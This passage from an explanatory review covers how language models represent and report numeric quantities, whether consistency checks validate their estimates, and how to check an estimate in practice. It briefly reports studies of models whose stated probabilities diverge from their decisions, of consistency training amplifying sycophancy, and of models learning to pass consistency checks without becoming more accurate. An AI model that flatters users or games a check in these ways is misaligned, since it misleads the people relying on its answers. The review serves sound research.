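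For most of the models, β was between about 0.5 and 1.3, so the spacing was close to logarithmic or more compressed. This analysis used the line along which the activations varied most. When AlQuabeh and colleagues instead trained a probe to predict the numbers themselves, β rose to between 1.15 and almost 15. Training a probe this way favors directions that stretch large numbers apart, which can hide the compression.

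The length of the numerals may explain part of the pattern. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues tested random letter strings ordered by length. In one model, Pythia-2.8B, β was 0.53 for letters and 0.54 for numbers, and the letter strings were almost as well ordered as the numbers. In every model they tested, however, the numbers lined up better along a single dimension than the letter strings did.

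The compression is also clearer for numerals than for facts about the world. When AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis on questions about real entities, the rank correlation between Llama-3.1-8B's activations and the true values was 0.84 for birth years but only 0.63 for populations. They considered the population results too disordered for β to mean much.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (March 2026), Cacioli tried to reconcile the logarithmic findings with earlier work in which linear probes had recovered numbers. The study measured the distance between a model's activations for every pair among 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the layers of Llama-3-8B where the pattern was strongest, the difference between two numbers' logarithms accounted for 83–88% of the variation in these distances, while the difference between the numbers themselves accounted for 14–32%.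 Logarithmic spacing also fit better than linear spacing in Mistral-7B, and for durations and lengths as well as plain numbers.

Cacioli argues that both sets of findings are correct. The overall arrangement is logarithmic, but a linear probe can still recover the values because a logarithmic curve is smooth and nearly straight over short stretches. The findings differ because one method measures how far apart the numbers are in the model's representation, while the other tests whether their values can be recovered from it.

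This orderly arrangement didn't guarantee good answers. When the models compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama was right 78.5% of the time and Mistral 74.8%. Both did no better than chance on durations and distances in mixed units, although they arranged those quantities just as logarithmically. This is probably because the arrangement didn't carry over from one unit to another. Activations for the same amount in two units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit. Cacioli didn't repeat the comparisons with a single unit, so the models may have failed to convert.

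He also pushed the activations along the direction that tracked magnitude and measured how much the comparisons changed. In an early layer of Llama, this had 4.1 times as much effect as pushing in a random direction. In the layer with the strongest logarithmic pattern, it had only 1.2 times as much. The corresponding ratios in Mistral were closer, at 2.9 and 2.3. Late layers might use magnitude in a way that pushing in one direction can't reveal, and with only 26 numbers to fit, many different directions would have tracked magnitude perfectly. Still, the results suggest that the clearest pattern in a model's activations may not be the one behind its answers.

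### Values that models encode but don't report

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, February 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models can represent quantities accurately but express them poorly. Yuchi, Du and Eisner tested seven open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models were always right when both numbers were in the same notation. When the notations differed, they were right only 50–70% of the time, and two of them almost always picked the second number.

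Probes did far better on the same comparisons, identifying the larger number 94–99% of the time. A single direction in Mistral-7B's activations also gave each number's size with a typical error of 2.3%, which rose to 19% for numbers in real scientific papers.

The comparison favours the probes, however, because Yuchi and colleagues trained them on many labelled examples of this exact task, while the models saw one example in the prompt. Ordinary training on the task raised the models' own accuracy from 57% to 92% on average. When the researchers also trained the activations to support the probe, the average rose to 95%, which suggests that better internal values can lead to better answers. One of the seven models did slightly worse with the extra training.

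The probes' accuracy also depended on notation. A probe that Yuchi and colleagues trained only on ordinary decimals was much less accurate on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation did even worse on decimals. A probe trained on both worked almost perfectly. The models therefore have some common code for magnitude, but a probe trained on only one notation may not detect it. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models use this code when they answer.

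*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) describes an arrangement that would fit the idea of different routes. It examines four models' activations for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about counting, comparing, adding and other tasks. In Qwen2.5-Math, the activations for different tasks mostly varied along different directions, with an overlap typically below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet a linear transformation could usually map one task's arrangement of the numbers onto another's, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. The relations between the numbers were similar across tasks, but the model encoded them separately for each one.

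A model built this way could have good information about a quantity and still answer two questions about it inconsistently if it translated imperfectly between tasks. This inference is speculative, because Hu and colleagues studied nine small numbers, not estimates, and didn't link the arrangements to contradictory answers. Yuchi and colleagues also included the numbers in the prompt, so their models only had to read them, not estimate anything.

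### What compression would do to sums and units

Logarithmic spacing inside a model doesn't by itself mean that its estimates are compressed, with small quantities too high and large ones too low. But if they are, they should produce violations of a predictable size. The following derivation assumes that a model's estimate of a quantity with true value t is

estimate = c · tˢ,

where c is a constant and s is below 1. (The slopes of −0.21 to −0.48 that researchers have measured correspond to values of s between about 0.5 and 0.8.) If a whole consists of k equal parts, each part is t/k, and the estimates of the parts sum to

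k · c · (t/k)ˢ = k^(1−s) · c · tˢ.

The sum is therefore k^(1−s) times the estimate of the whole, whatever c is. With s = 0.7, the sum for ten equal parts is about twice the estimate of the whole. The excess is smaller when the parts are unequal. For the same s, it would be 23% for two equal parts and 18% for an 80–20 split.

The effect on units depends on where the compression occurs. Suppose it acts on the numeral, so that a model pulls any number it writes towards the same middling size. A length of t kilometres is 1,000t metres, so the answer in metres is c · (1,000t)ˢ. Converted back to kilometres, this is

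1,000^(s−1) · c · tˢ,

or about 0.13 times the answer in kilometres if s is 0.7. If the compression instead acts on the model's knowledge of the object, the model starts from the same distorted length both times and the converted answers agree.

| s | Sum ÷ whole, 2 parts | Sum ÷ whole, 4 parts | Sum ÷ whole, 10 parts | Metres ÷ kilometres after conversion, if compression acts on the numeral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
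| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 3.16 | 0.03 |

A part is both a smaller object and a smaller number than the whole, so only a change of units can separate the two kinds of compression. Even then, finding no shift is ambiguous, because the converted answers would also be equal if a model pulled numbers towards a typical size for each unit, such as a few hundred for kilometres and a few hundred thousand for metres.

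The prediction for sums also assumes that the same rule distorts each answer separately, which compression across a set of items doesn't guarantee. Suppose a country of 20 million people has four regions, with populations of 1, 2, 5 and 12 million. An estimator given only the total and the number of regions might reasonably answer 5 million for each. These estimates are as compressed as possible, since they don't vary at all, yet they add up to exactly 20 million. A model with compressed estimates can therefore still pass an additivity check.

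The closest evidence on where compression occurs is Cacioli's finding that activations for the same amount differ between units. This fits compression of the numeral, but it concerns how models encode numbers in the prompt, not how they produce estimates. The currency experiments by Bui and colleagues are evidence against numeral compression in models that show their working, because these models usually start from a dollar figure, and any distortion in it would carry over unchanged to other currencies. If numerals are compressed, the effect is most likely to appear when a model has to answer immediately.

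A direct test would ask a model for the same lengths in different units, in separate sessions and without reasoning. Kilometres and metres are a poor choice because the predicted shift for s = 0.7 is 0.9 orders of magnitude, which a tester could mistake for a slipped decimal point. With kilometres and centimetres, the predicted shift would be 1.5 orders of magnitude, which no slipped decimal point can produce.

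### Searching for beliefs by consistency alone

The research described so far uses consistency to test answers, but Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used it to search a model's activations for what the model represents as true. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. They reasoned that few other features have this structure, so a probe whose readings have it might reveal the model's knowledge even when its answers are false.

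Their method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one ending in "yes" and one in "no", and records the activations for both. A probe assigns each statement a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋. Training then minimises

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term makes the two probabilities sum to 1. The second pushes one of them towards zero, because otherwise the probe could satisfy the first term by assigning 50% to everything. Training does not use the correct answers.

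Averaged over five language models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. A probe with access to the correct answers reached 83.7%. Starting prompts with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but didn't lower the method's accuracy.

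Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the structure isn't specific to truth. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question contains the letter q, a probe can assign p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The two probabilities then always sum to 1 and one is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. A probe for an arbitrary feature can therefore score as well as a probe for truth.

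The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. In many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, the probe learned to tell the two words apart perfectly. The probes' average accuracy at identifying whether reviews were positive fell to chance. In another experiment, each prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion.

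Simpler methods that find the most prominent difference in the activations made similar predictions without using consistency. This suggests that the original method worked because truth happened to be prominent in its prompts, not because truth is consistent.

The same objection applies to a search for estimates. Suppose a researcher trained a probe so that its readings for a country's regions summed to its reading for the country. Population adds up this way, but so do land area, electricity use and the number of schools. The readings could also all be ten times too large and still sum correctly. To identify a probe that reads population, the researcher would need some true population figures, or evidence that the model uses the reading when asked about population.

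### Whether a model's estimates are beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein earlier found that probes trained on true and false statements were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40–60% accurate once the data included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Drawing on such failures, they argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that neither accuracy on a set of facts nor consistency is enough to identify a belief, because other features can pass either test. For example, "most Westerners believe this" is a consistent feature that agrees with the truth on most well-known facts.

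They propose that an internal representation counts as a belief to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should have learned.
- Coherence: it roughly follows the rules of logic and probability, and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: it guides what the model does.

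Some sceptics deny that a system trained to predict words can have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but tracking the truth was useful for that. Whether a language model tracks the truth depends on its internal workings, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open the possibility that no representation will meet their conditions.

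On this account, a violation doesn't show that a model has no belief about a quantity, because coherence is a matter of degree and people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. A consistency check on answers also doesn't test the other conditions. Probing studies suggest problems with two of these, uniformity and use. The probes that Yuchi and colleagues trained on one notation did badly on another, and the layers Cacioli found most orderly had little effect on comparisons.

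In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the probabilities they state, without needing access to activations. They gave models descriptions of patients, asked for the probability of a disease, and asked in a separate session whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability summarises everything the model has inferred about the patient, the decision should add no information about the true diagnosis once that probability is known. Higher stated probabilities should also shift decisions towards those appropriate for a patient who has the disease.

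The test covered four data sets and four model setups: GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities left out, though usually only a little. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. Decisions moved in the right direction as stated probabilities rose in most combinations, with one clear exception.

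This fits the idea that models encode more than they report, although the decision and the probability could also have come from different processes. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each probability equalled the weighted average of the probabilities for subgroups of patients. Models that did well on decisions didn't necessarily do well on this check. A model can act in line with the number it states even if that number conflicts with others it gives, so the two kinds of consistency need separate tests. Passing both wouldn't prove that a model believes the number it states, since it could misreport its belief and choose its actions to match.

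Conversely, a model in a guessing game can give consistent answers without having a fixed value behind them. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, told a model to choose one of ten numbers secretly and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they copied the conversation and asked the copy which number the model had chosen, then continued the original conversation, which did not include that question.

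The model's choice changed in almost every game. GPT-4o named a different number after 43% of turns and Claude 3.7 Sonnet after every turn, but neither contradicted itself in its answers to the other player. Reasoning didn't reliably make the choice more stable, and the rate of change rose with reasoning from 17% to 29% in one model and from 38% to 54% in another. When the ten options were things instead of numbers, the choice changed less often, after 11–38% of turns.

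The secret number is a special case, because the model has no fact to recall and nothing in the conversation records its choice. When the conversation did contain the choice, the number stayed stable. Asking the copy is also only another form of questioning, and it might prompt the model to choose again. But the game illustrates how answers can agree without a stored value, as long as each new answer fits the previous ones.

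Training affected the two kinds of consistency differently. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on games without contradictions, the share of games in which it contradicted itself fell from 100% to 14%, but the rate at which its secret number changed fell only from 37% to 32%. When they instead penalised changes in the probabilities it gave to the ten numbers, the rate at which the secret number changed fell to 14%, but the model still contradicted itself in every game.

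## How far passing a check validates an estimate

In the guessing game, a model could give consistent answers without having settled on a number. For people who rely on estimates, the more practical question is whether a number that passes the checks is any more likely to be right.

A failed consistency check proves that there is an error. If two answers should be equal but differ, at least one is off by half the gap or more. There is also fairly good experimental evidence that models with more consistent answers tend to be more accurate. But a user needs to know whether a particular answer is correct, and a consistent answer can easily be wrong even if more consistent models are usually more accurate.

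### Consistency and later accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency predicts accuracy in forecasting, where a tester can check consistency immediately but has to wait for the outcomes to check accuracy. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. The forecasters were eight models from that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1-preview, with and without written reasoning.

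Their main score, like the Dutch book score in Andrews and Sarkar's study, is a profit that a trader can guarantee, but the betting rules differ. A trader who moves a stated probability from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of p and its negation a probability of q. The trader moves them to r and 1 − r, choosing r so that the profit is the same either way. This profit is

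violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Paleka and colleagues used the probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 as their threshold. The trader moves this pair to 0.45 and 0.55 and makes a profit of 0.01. For 0.89 and 0.01, the profit is 0.057. The researchers also used the score based on a forecaster who simulates the world many times.

The table shows the ten relations they checked and how strongly violations of each correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

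| Relation | Requirement | Site questions, trading score | Site questions, simulation score | News questions, trading score | News questions, simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Rewording | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consequence (A implies B) | P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| "And" with "or" | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
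| Limits on "and" | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Limits on "or" | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| Splitting "or" | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
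| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The two conditional checks were the best predictors overall. They resemble a Fermi check because they compare a direct answer with a product of separate answers. Negation, the simplest relation, predicted accuracy on the site questions, but the correlation was negative on the news questions. With so few forecasters, some of these differences may be due to chance.

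Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than answering 50% every time, because including them would have made the correlations look stronger. They acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both forecasting and staying consistent. But general ability doesn't seem to fully explain the correlations, because the models' error rates on a standard knowledge exam correlated less strongly with their Brier scores (0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions) than the combined consistency scores did.

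Nobody seems to have repeated this analysis on current models. In a 2026 comparison of 15 models, Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but they covered only stock returns. The pattern may not hold for every kind of question. Paleka and colleagues mention an earlier study that found little or no correlation between consistency under rewording and accuracy on questions about common misconceptions.

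### Making forecasts consistent

If inconsistency caused the inaccuracy, removing it should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. For each question, their program generated a related one, such as its negation, prompted the model for both forecasts, and replaced the original forecast with the value the trader would have moved it to. They also repeated the procedure on its own output, up to four times.

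The corrected forecasts became more consistent on the relation used for the correction, and more so with each repetition. But they didn't reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other relations.

The procedure didn't guarantee consistency even on the chosen relation, because it generated a separate partner for each question. Suppose a model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a rewording of it and 0.7 for a rewording of that. The procedure corrects the first forecast against the second, to about 0.55, and the second against the third, to about 0.65, so the first two forecasts still disagree after correction.

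*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several corrections on a newer forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search. The test used 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, and another model wrote related questions for each. The paper's own method trained a smaller model to read all the related forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revise each forecast.

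| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums | Change in violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to revise the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Combining ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last two methods both removed every violation, but one made the forecasts slightly more accurate and the other made them less accurate. The two methods that improved accuracy the most left some violations. So the amount of inconsistency a method removes is a poor predictor of how much it improves accuracy.

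As with the coffee figures, replacing estimates with the nearest consistent set can make an individual estimate worse. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The correction changes both to 45%, which makes the first forecast less accurate if 40% was right.

### From models to single answers

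A correlation across models can be perfect even if agreement reveals almost nothing about a particular answer. Suppose a model estimates a quantity by two routes, and the log error of each answer is a common part c plus a separate part, e₁ or e₂. The common part cancels, so the gap between the answers is e₁ − e₂. The table gives invented figures, in orders of magnitude, for two models whose errors follow bell curves. "Typical" means root-mean-square.

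| | Spread of common part | Spread of each separate part | Typical gap | Typical error | Typical error when the gap is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Model A's typical gap and typical error are both half of model B's, so a tester who picked the more consistent model would also pick the more accurate one. But even when model B's two answers agree exactly, they are typically off by a factor of about four, almost the same as its usual error.

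When the two answers agree exactly, their typical error is √((1 + ρ)/2) times its usual size, where ρ is the share of the error variance that the answers have in common. For both models in the table, ρ is 0.9, so the typical error is less than 3% smaller when the answers agree. Even if the answers had no error in common, it would be only 29% smaller.

How strongly agreement supports an estimate therefore depends mainly on ρ, which varies by task. In Atta-Duncan's exact word problems, models almost never gave the same wrong answer in every notation, so agreement was strong evidence that the answer was correct. Gaps can also be more informative than this formula suggests if difficult questions increase both parts of the error, as they may have done in Potash's experiment.

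### Errors common to all of a model's answers

For real-world estimates, ρ may be very high. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, a November 2026 preprint, Fortuna and Bertalanič asked each of 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi questions from Kalyan and colleagues' benchmark hundreds of times, collecting 2.51 million answers. Depending on the model, between 12% and 34% of answers were within half an order of magnitude of the truth, and between 30% and 63% were off by a factor of more than 100.

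They separated the log error of each answer into three parts:

error = μ + c + u,

where μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is its additional average error on that question, and u is the part that varies between repetitions. For the median model, c accounted for 0.906 of the variance. In mean squared error, N answers to a question are worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so thirty answers are worth about 1.1.

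Averaging thirty answers on the log scale reduced the typical absolute error by a median of 1.7% and by at most 5.4%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the same averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error for each question and run, the remaining errors of two answers were almost uncorrelated. The answers scattered independently around the wrong value, so the poor result doesn't mean that they influenced each other. A tester who repeated a question thirty times and found a narrow spread would have learned very little about the accuracy of the answers.

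All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and the median model switched from one to the other at about two million. But this compression explained only 17% of the variance of c for the median model. After the researchers removed it, different models' average errors on a question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, so two models that agree may both be wrong in the same direction. None of the 4,928 combinations of models they tried was significantly more accurate than a team made up only of the best model.

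The cause of these common errors is unclear. The models might have learned from similar texts, or the questions might be misleading. Errors in the answer key are not the main cause, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers made little difference.

Debate made the copies of a model agree more but barely improved their accuracy. When five copies saw each other's answers and revised their own twice, the typical spread fell by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 orders of magnitude. In 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave an identical number on half or more of the questions. But the variance of c hardly changed, and the team's error was only 2.1% lower than that of a single copy before the debate. In a second set of runs, copies that revised without seeing each other's answers became less alike but improved at least as much.

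In the debates between copies of one model, software had misread some of the answers the copies exchanged, but excluding the affected teams gave the same result.

These figures may not apply to the best current models. The models tested had 3 to 72 billion parameters, ran with reasoning switched off, and had to write their final number before explaining it. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that longer reasoning, or looking up a reference value for each factor, might reduce the common error, but they didn't test either.

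### When taking a median helps

In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about combining answers. They asked ten models to estimate how many marbles, sweets or coins fit into various containers, and to predict the following year's values of some economic and other statistics and how US states would vote in 2024. For each question, they compared the median of 30 answers with a single answer at the setting that removes randomness.

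On the container questions, taking the median reduced Mixtral-8x7B's average error from 12.8 times the true value to 1.6 times, and Llama-2-70B's from 29 times to 0.5 times. It made almost no difference for GPT-4, the strongest model in the study: its error fell from 1.04 to 1.00 on containers and stayed at 0.08 for future statistics and 0.05 for the election.

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from how they measured error. Chuang and colleagues divided the error by the true value, so a few wild answers can dominate the average. When they asked how many marbles fill a one-cup measure, Mixtral-8x7B's answers ranged from 0 to 73,384, with a median of 81. The true number is 62, so the largest answer has a relative error of about 1,183 but a log error of 3.1. Using the median removes such outliers, which reduces relative error a lot and log error much less.

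The models' answers also varied more. Chuang and colleagues used a setting that produces more random variation, and several of their models were weak. When Fortuna and Bertalanič tried the same container questions with their own models, ρ fell to 0.76. Averaging thirty answers reduced one model's error by 22%, but the median improvement was still only 2.1%.

Both results fit the explanation that taking a median removes random variation between answers but not an error the answers share. A median therefore helps when the variation is large, but the remaining error can be substantial. On the container questions, GPT-4's median was still off by an average of 100% of the true number.

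### Which errors each check can expose

Consistency checks can find some common errors that repetition misses, but only if the error affects the two sides of a relation differently. Suppose a model multiplies every quantity estimate by k. If one side of a relation multiplies m estimates together and the other side multiplies n, the two sides end up apart by a factor of

k^(m − n).

An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor can pass many consistency checks. If every estimate is twice its true value, the parts still add up to the total, the daily rate times 365 still equals the annual figure, and the ratio of any two estimates is still correct. The error appears only when the two sides of a check multiply together different numbers of estimates. For example, population times consumption per person should equal total consumption, but here the product would be four times the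 true value and the estimated total only twice.

A model is unlikely to multiply all its answers by the same number, but a single wrong fact can have that effect on a group of related answers. Suppose a model takes a cup of coffee to be 0.3 litres when the true average is 0.15. All of its answers in litres (the annual total, the daily total, the amounts at home and elsewhere, and the amount per person) double and remain consistent with each other. Population times consumption per person still matches the total, because both amounts double while the population is unchanged. The Fermi formula based on cups per drinker also agrees, because it uses the same cup size.

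To find this error, a tester needs a calculation that doesn't use the size of a cup. The tester could ask the model how many kilograms of coffee beans the country uses each year and how many litres people brew from a kilogram, then multiply the two. If the model gets both right, the result will be half of its other estimates.

| Error | Checks it can pass | Checks that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
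| Random variation between answers | Any check within a single session | Repeating and rewording the question |
| Failed unit conversion | Order, if the error preserves the ranking | Units, and rates against totals |
| Small quantities too high and large ones too low | Order | Addition with many parts, and sometimes a change of units |
| Every estimate too high by the same factor | Order, addition, ratios and units | A product of two estimates, or a quantity with a known value |
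| One wrong fact behind several answers | Any check whose answers all depend on that fact in the same way | A route that doesn't use the fact, or a similar quantity with a known value |

A quantity with a known value appears twice because it brings in outside information.

### Training models to be consistent

Since violations are cheap to measure, a developer could train a model to avoid them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a major machine learning conference, argue that developers should. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it never directly penalises a contradiction between two of them. Pres and colleagues propose to maximise

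ordinary training objective + λ × consistency,

where λ sets how much consistency matters. They argue that it is often easier to judge whether two answers fit together than to produce the right ones, and that a language model can do much of the judging.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalizing probabilities by the guaranteed profit a Dutch book could make from them. By de Finetti's theorem, if the penalty is zero, no other test of the same answers could find a contradiction. A list of separate checks, like the ten that Paleka and colleagues used, might miss a contradiction. The paper proposes similar penalties for preferences and for choices under uncertainty, but reports no experiments.

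Training a model to be consistent can spread an error instead of correcting it. Suppose a country drinks 9.1 billion litres of coffee a year, and a model gives the correct daily figure of 25 million litres but an annual figure of 12 billion. Training could remove the contradiction by lowering the annual figure to 9.1 billion or by raising the daily one to 33 million, and either change would eliminate the penalty for inconsistency.

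Uninformative answers can also pass a consistency check. A model that answers 0 to every question about an amount passes every addition check. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the checks on negation, rewording and total probability. Dragonevskiy's training runs showed that this can happen in practice.

Training for agreement may also strengthen a model's existing faults. Pres and colleagues cite *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) as evidence that this training can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in models built to study such faults.

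Supporters of consistency training accept much of this. Pres and colleagues recommend combining it with ordinary training, or limiting how far the model can move from its original answers. They also say it isn't yet clear when consistency makes a model more reliable and when it makes the model too rigid. Andrews says coherent beliefs can be arbitrary, so his penalties should only supplement other training signals.

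The experiment by Yuan and colleagues suggests that combining consistency with accuracy on past questions can work. They gave roughly equal weight to accuracy, consistency, and closeness to the original forecasts, and the resulting model was more accurate and more consistent on new questions. But without access to the reasoning behind the related forecasts, the model's improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using related questions to gather evidence, which a penalty for inconsistency doesn't do by itself.

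Another objection is that once developers train a model to pass a check, passing it is weaker evidence of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found correlations between consistency and accuracy in forecasters that had not been adjusted to pass their checks. When they adjusted one, its consistency improved without a reliable gain in accuracy. They conclude that a model could learn to satisfy the measure without forecasting better, and suggest having an adversary keep inventing checks that the model is likely to fail.

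A developer can also leave some relations out of training and test only on those. This would catch a model that had learned only the trained relations, but not one that had become consistent on all of them and was still wrong. Consistency is better evidence of accuracy when the model wasn't trained for it. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which training on the outcomes of forecasts, not on consistency, reduced violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark.

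### A procedure for checking an estimate

Someone who wants to use a model's estimate can run the checks in the following order, starting with the ones that take the least effort, to correct simple mistakes before they affect later steps. Each question should go in a separate session.

1. Define the quantity precisely, including its date, its unit, what it covers, and whether the answer should be a mean or a median. Decide how large an error would matter. A coffee importer may need to be within 10%, while a factor of two may be enough for a rough plan.

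2. Ask the question about ten times in several wordings. If the answers vary by more than the acceptable error, no single answer is reliable enough, and the median is a better starting point. If they barely vary, the model is repeatable, but this says almost nothing about whether it is right.

3. Ask for the same quantity in another unit and as a rate. If a gap is close to a whole number of orders of magnitude, read the responses, because the cause may be a failed conversion or the software that extracted the numbers. Any other gap that persists across wordings is a contradiction. Agreement makes a conversion error unlikely but offers little further support, since a model can convert the same wrong figure correctly every time.

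4. Ask for parts that cover the whole, first two and then more. If their sum exceeds the whole by a growing amount, the model probably overestimates small quantities, and estimates of very small or very large quantities need particular caution. If the sum falls short, check whether the model is reporting medians. If the parts add up, the whole set could still be too high or too low by the same factor.

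5. Estimate the quantity by a second route that shares as few facts as possible with the first. If the results differ by more than the acceptable error, look up the least certain facts instead of averaging the two results. If they agree, the estimate has some support, but how much depends on how different the routes really are.

6. Run the same procedure on about 20 similar quantities whose true values are available, and measure the errors. This is the only step that measures errors common to all of a model's answers, so it is the one to keep if there is time for only one. The known quantities should be about as large as the target, because the direction of the error can depend on size. Published figures may have appeared in the model's training text, so the error on an unpublished quantity is probably larger.

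The error range should come from testing the procedure on similar quantities with known values, not from how closely the answers agree. In the coffee example, the four annual totals ran from 9.1 to 14 billion litres, with a geometric mean of about 11 billion. Suppose the tester repeats the procedure for drinks with published sales figures, and 18 of the 20 estimates fall within a factor of three of those figures. A reasonable range for coffee is then about 4 to 34 billion litres, even though the four totals differ by a factor of only 1.5. If there are no similar quantities with known values, the tester can report that the answers are consistent but has no basis for saying how accurate they are.
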